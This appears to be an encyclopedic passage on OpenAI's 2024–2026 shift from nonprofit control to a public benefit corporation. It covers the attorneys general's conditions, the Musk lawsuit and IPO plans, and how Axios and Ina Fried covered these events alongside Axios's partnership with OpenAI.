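OpenAI was already planning to change its structure when Murati resigned. Axios' *OpenAI hits more turbulence* (2024), the AI+ lead item on her exit, cited a source who said that the board was considering changes to nonprofit control but had not adopted a final plan. The source added that investors in a new funding round could ask for their money back if the changes did not happen within two years. OpenAI said that the nonprofit was "core to our mission and will continue to exist", which left open whether it would keep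 control. Fried probably worked on the Axios item, because she opened the issue by joking that she had come home from New York to "just a little bit of news".

OpenAI closed the round in early October, raising $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Its board published its plan for the new structure on 27 December. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a possibility Bloomberg had reported earlier. The nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares, and independent financial advisers would determine the size of a fair stake. The nonprofit would then use its wealth for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

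The board's case was mainly about money. "We once again need to raise more capital than we'd imagined," it wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk* (Ghaffary, 2024). The board argued that investors wanted ordinary shares at this scale instead of OpenAI's unusual arrangement. It also expected the nonprofit to become one of the best-resourced in history.

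Leike wrote that the plan was "not what I signed up for", and that the nonprofit would replace its mission of making AGI benefit everyone with modest charitable projects. He thought it should pay for AI governance, safety research and help for workers affected by AI. Brundage also criticised the narrower mission, according to The Decoder (2024). Leike worked for a competitor by then, but Brundage had left the industry partly to avoid such conflicts of interest.

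A fair price for the shares would not have resolved this objection. The nonprofit could spend the money on schools and clinics, but without control it could no longer dismiss the chief executive or stop the release of a model it considered dangerous. The 2019 agreements put the mission first, which the directors of a public benefit corporation would not have to do.

Fried had recently interviewed the board's chair, Bret Taylor, on stage in San Francisco, and a photograph of the two illustrated Axios' *OpenAI confirms plans to separate its nonprofit and for-profit arms* (2024). In May 2025 OpenAI kept the public benefit corporation but dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, as Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) reported.

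## OpenAI's restructuring, the Musk trial and Axios's own deal, 2025–2026

Axios published at least three reports on the end of the dispute over OpenAI's structure, two in May 2025 and one that October. The copies on its website have no bylines, and nothing else confirms that Fried wrote any of them. She certainly wrote a March 2026 scoop about a fusion company in which Altman has a large stake. By then Axios also had a business deal with OpenAI, which the two companies had announced in January 2025.

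### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a letter that the nonprofit would stay in control of the business. OpenAI still intended to create the public benefit corporation proposed in its December plan, but the nonprofit would now get shares without giving up control.

Investors still made an important gain because, as Axios pointed out the next day, a public benefit corporation doesn't cap their earnings as the capped-profit company did. OpenAI also stood to keep tens of billions of dollars in recent funding that depended on a restructuring. For a round led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the deadline to restructure was the end of the year.

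Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation*. (The same article wrongly dated OpenAI's founding to 2017.)

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the new plan a commitment to the status quo "with some changes around the margins", and argued that the status quo had already failed. He said OpenAI had led the industry in rushing risky technology to market since November 2023. Axios wrote that the nonprofit's board could in theory fire Altman again but was now "much more tightly under his control". Its only evidence was that nearly all the directors had changed. The new board had backed Altman after the WilmerHale review, but that does not prove it would never oppose him.

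### What the attorneys general obtained

An attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer, whose duties include ensuring that charities use their assets for their stated purpose. OpenAI incorporated its charity in Delaware, where the attorney general represents charities' beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, including those of out-of-state charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024, hired the financial adviser Moelis to help analyse the deal, and coordinated with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta.

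Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI. Bonta's agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), sends disputes to a San Francisco court. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and it depends on OpenAI having given his office accurate and complete information.

The strongest conditions concern safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

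Other conditions make it harder to weaken the nonprofit later. The nonprofit must approve any change to the company's stated mission and any sale of the company. It must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to losing its right to appoint directors. The state can then hire experts to examine the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. The company must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

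### The foundation's shares

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The deal valued the company at $500 billion, according to Axios' *OpenAI reorg sets up $500 billion for-profit AI behemoth*. The foundation received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at that valuation. Microsoft held roughly 27%, or about $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

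The foundation also has a warrant, a contractual right to obtain more shares in future at a set price. According to OpenAI, the warrant will give the foundation "significant additional equity" if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Such a rise would value OpenAI at more than $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

It is hard to judge whether the nonprofit got a fair price. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued that a fair deal would have left it with more than half the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In his view, the nonprofit was selling its claim on the enormous profits that AGI might bring. Its 26% stake was still larger than the one reportedly under discussion in January 2025, which was worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025),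 by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, put that earlier offer at 9% to 19% of the company. The group pointed out that OpenAI had not fully disclosed the terms of the warrant or the old profit caps, so outsiders could not compare what the nonprofit gained with what it gave up.

The group also worried that the warrant could affect safety decisions. The foundation will become much richer if the company grows very fast, but its committee is supposed to stop releases that are too dangerous.

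### Whether the foundation really has control

The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, called Class N, which only it holds and which lets it appoint every director. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger than the foundation's 26%, but Microsoft cannot appoint any directors. The foundation would keep this power even if sales of new shares made its stake much smaller, and only its own board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

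The foundation can also remove directors. Shareholders can do so by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, investors opposing a foundation with a 26% stake would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes. That would be difficult, but it would get easier if the foundation's stake fell.

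The main objection is that the two boards overlap. When the restructuring was completed, the foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Seven of the eight were therefore judging themselves when the foundation's board assessed the company's directors. OpenAI had agreed that a second foundation director would leave the company's board within a year.

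OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success together. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control" and that no one else in the industry had stronger mission-focused governance. Weissman called the control "illusory" and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's directors seemed to do so when they fired Altman in November 2023, saying they were doing their duty to its mission. But staff and investors forced them to reverse the decision within days, which arguably supports Weissman's point.

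The overlap should matter less for safety than for other decisions. On safety questions, a person who sits on both boards has a legal duty on each to put the mission first. On other questions, such as lobbying, the company's directors may also weigh profit, while the foundation's directors still owe their loyalty to the mission. The attorneys general recognised the problem and required annual training for directors who serve on both boards. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

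Not For Private Gain concluded that the result was much better than the December plan but weaker than the old arrangement, in which the nonprofit controlled the management of the business. The foundation has real legal powers, but they will matter little if directors are unwilling to use them when doing so would cost the company money.

Axios's October report covered little of this. It gave the sizes of the ownership stakes and the terms of Microsoft's new contract, but left out the attorneys general, the safety committee and the overlapping boards. The only critic it named was Musk, who owns a competitor. The Smart Brevity layout did not help, because two of the four bullets under "The other side" were about Microsoft's contract and contained no criticism. The opening sentence was also misleading. It said OpenAI was "splitting itself" into a nonprofit and a for-profit, but OpenAI had had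 both since 2019.

### Fried's report on Helion

Fried reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 23 March 2026 that OpenAI was in advanced talks to buy electricity from Helion Energy, a startup trying to generate power from nuclear fusion. The website copy is unsigned, but Fried's author page, Axios' *Ina Fried*, lists the story. Her one source, an unnamed person familiar with the situation, said OpenAI could initially secure 12.5% of Helion's production. The talks covered 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. Microsoft's 2023 deal with Helion was for 50 megawatts, a hundredth of the 2030 figure.

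Altman had led a $500 million investment round in Helion in 2021 and held a large stake of undisclosed size. Fried's source said Altman had left Helion's board and was not taking part in OpenAI's discussions with the company.

Altman confirmed part of the story that day. He said he had stepped down from Helion's board because serving on both boards had become untenable, and that he would keep a financial interest, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). But Reuters described the companies as starting to explore working together, which sounds less advanced than Fried's source had suggested, and Altman's announcement did not confirm the quantities. Fried warned that many conditions remained, including choosing a site, and that no private fusion company had yet reached scientific breakeven, a step towards producing more energy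 than the process consumes.

The deal is a good example of the conflicts of interest that OpenAI's board has to police. Altman, who partly owned Helion, stayed out of the talks, but he could still profit, since a very large order might raise Helion's value long before it delivered any electricity. OpenAI's negotiators also presumably worked for him. SoftBank had invested in both companies too.

California's conditions include a conflict-of-interest policy and an audit and risk committee made up only of independent directors. However, the company's board decides who counts as independent, and Not For Private Gain was concerned that some directors OpenAI called independent had ties to it through other organisations. Fried reported that Altman had recused himself, but not whether any independent directors had reviewed the proposed deal. OpenAI declined to comment to her.

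### Musk's lawsuit and the stock market listing

Elon Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, accused Altman, Brockman and the company of abandoning its charitable mission to make money. He brought two claims against them to trial in 2026: breach of charitable trust (misusing assets given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly). He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

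Reports differ on how much Musk sought. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, reported up to $180 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, while Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported $150 billion. Snappr's *Musk v. Altman* also gave $150 billion. According to that account, the money would have gone to the nonprofit, and Musk wanted the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman.

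On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had missed a three-year time limit for suing. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explained that the jurors therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that they did not decide on Microsoft's role either.

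Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, though it is unclear whether he has. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the deadline for his suit was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

The verdict removed one obstacle to listing OpenAI on the stock market. OpenAI has since filed confidentially for a listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, which put the company's valuation at $852 billion. Brockman said on 4 November 2026 that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By 1 December, the listing was expected in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

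OpenAI was still raising money privately at that point, seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Its September targets had been $30 billion and at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered them because investors were less interested than it had hoped. The foundation held 26% of OpenAI in October 2025, a stake that would be worth about $325 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation. Its current stake is probably smaller, because each sale of new shares reduces existing owners' percentages.

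### Axios's deal with OpenAI

Axios and OpenAI announced a three-year partnership on 15 January 2025, less than four months before OpenAI reversed its plan for the nonprofit. OpenAI agreed to pay for new Axios newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. In return, ChatGPT could use Axios journalism in its answers, with attribution and links. Axios could build its own products with OpenAI's technology (Axios, 2025), and its staff got access to OpenAI's business tools. Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei wrote that the company would not use AI to report stories.

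Axios did not disclose the payment. VandeHei called it "significant" but said that nothing Axios did depended on OpenAI, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). The deal also lets OpenAI train its models on Axios's work, a term that Axios's own news report on the partnership did not mention. Accounts differ on how much it covers. Press Gazette referred to content from Axios Local, the company's city newsletters, while CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) referred to all of Axios's free published coverage.

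In early 2026 the companies expanded the partnership to pay for nine more local newsletters, bringing the total to 13. Cohen said in *A Different Path on Local News*, an OpenAI newsletter, that this would take Axios to 43 communities.

The website copies of the three restructuring reports and Fried's Helion scoop do not mention Axios's partnership with OpenAI. CJR, a magazine about journalism, found that Axios usually left the deal out of its OpenAI coverage unless the story was about media deals. An anonymous Axios employee told the magazine that the lack of transparency had added to unease among reporters.

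VandeHei told CJR that the contract did not mention editorial independence because both sides took it for granted. He thought readers could decide for themselves whether Axios favoured OpenAI. But readers who do not know about the deal have no reason to wonder, and a one-line disclosure would inform them.

Axios's coverage of OpenAI did not obviously soften after the deal. In 2024 it had compared Altman's apologies to Mark Zuckerberg's, but also declared that people worried about AI catastrophe had lost the argument. In May 2025, with the deal in force, it wrote that Altman controlled the nonprofit's board and quoted Weissman's criticism at length. Fried's scoop drew attention to Altman's private stake in a company that OpenAI might pay. CJR noted that Axios had also kept covering allegations about ChatGPT's role in teenagers' suicides.

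The October 2025 report was the most favourable to OpenAI, because it quoted Taylor but no critic and left out the conditions the attorneys general had imposed. But Axios had made similar omissions before it had any deal. For example, its website reports on the end of the superalignment team left out the computing power the team had been promised. A handful of stories by different writers is also too small a sample to show a slight change in tone.
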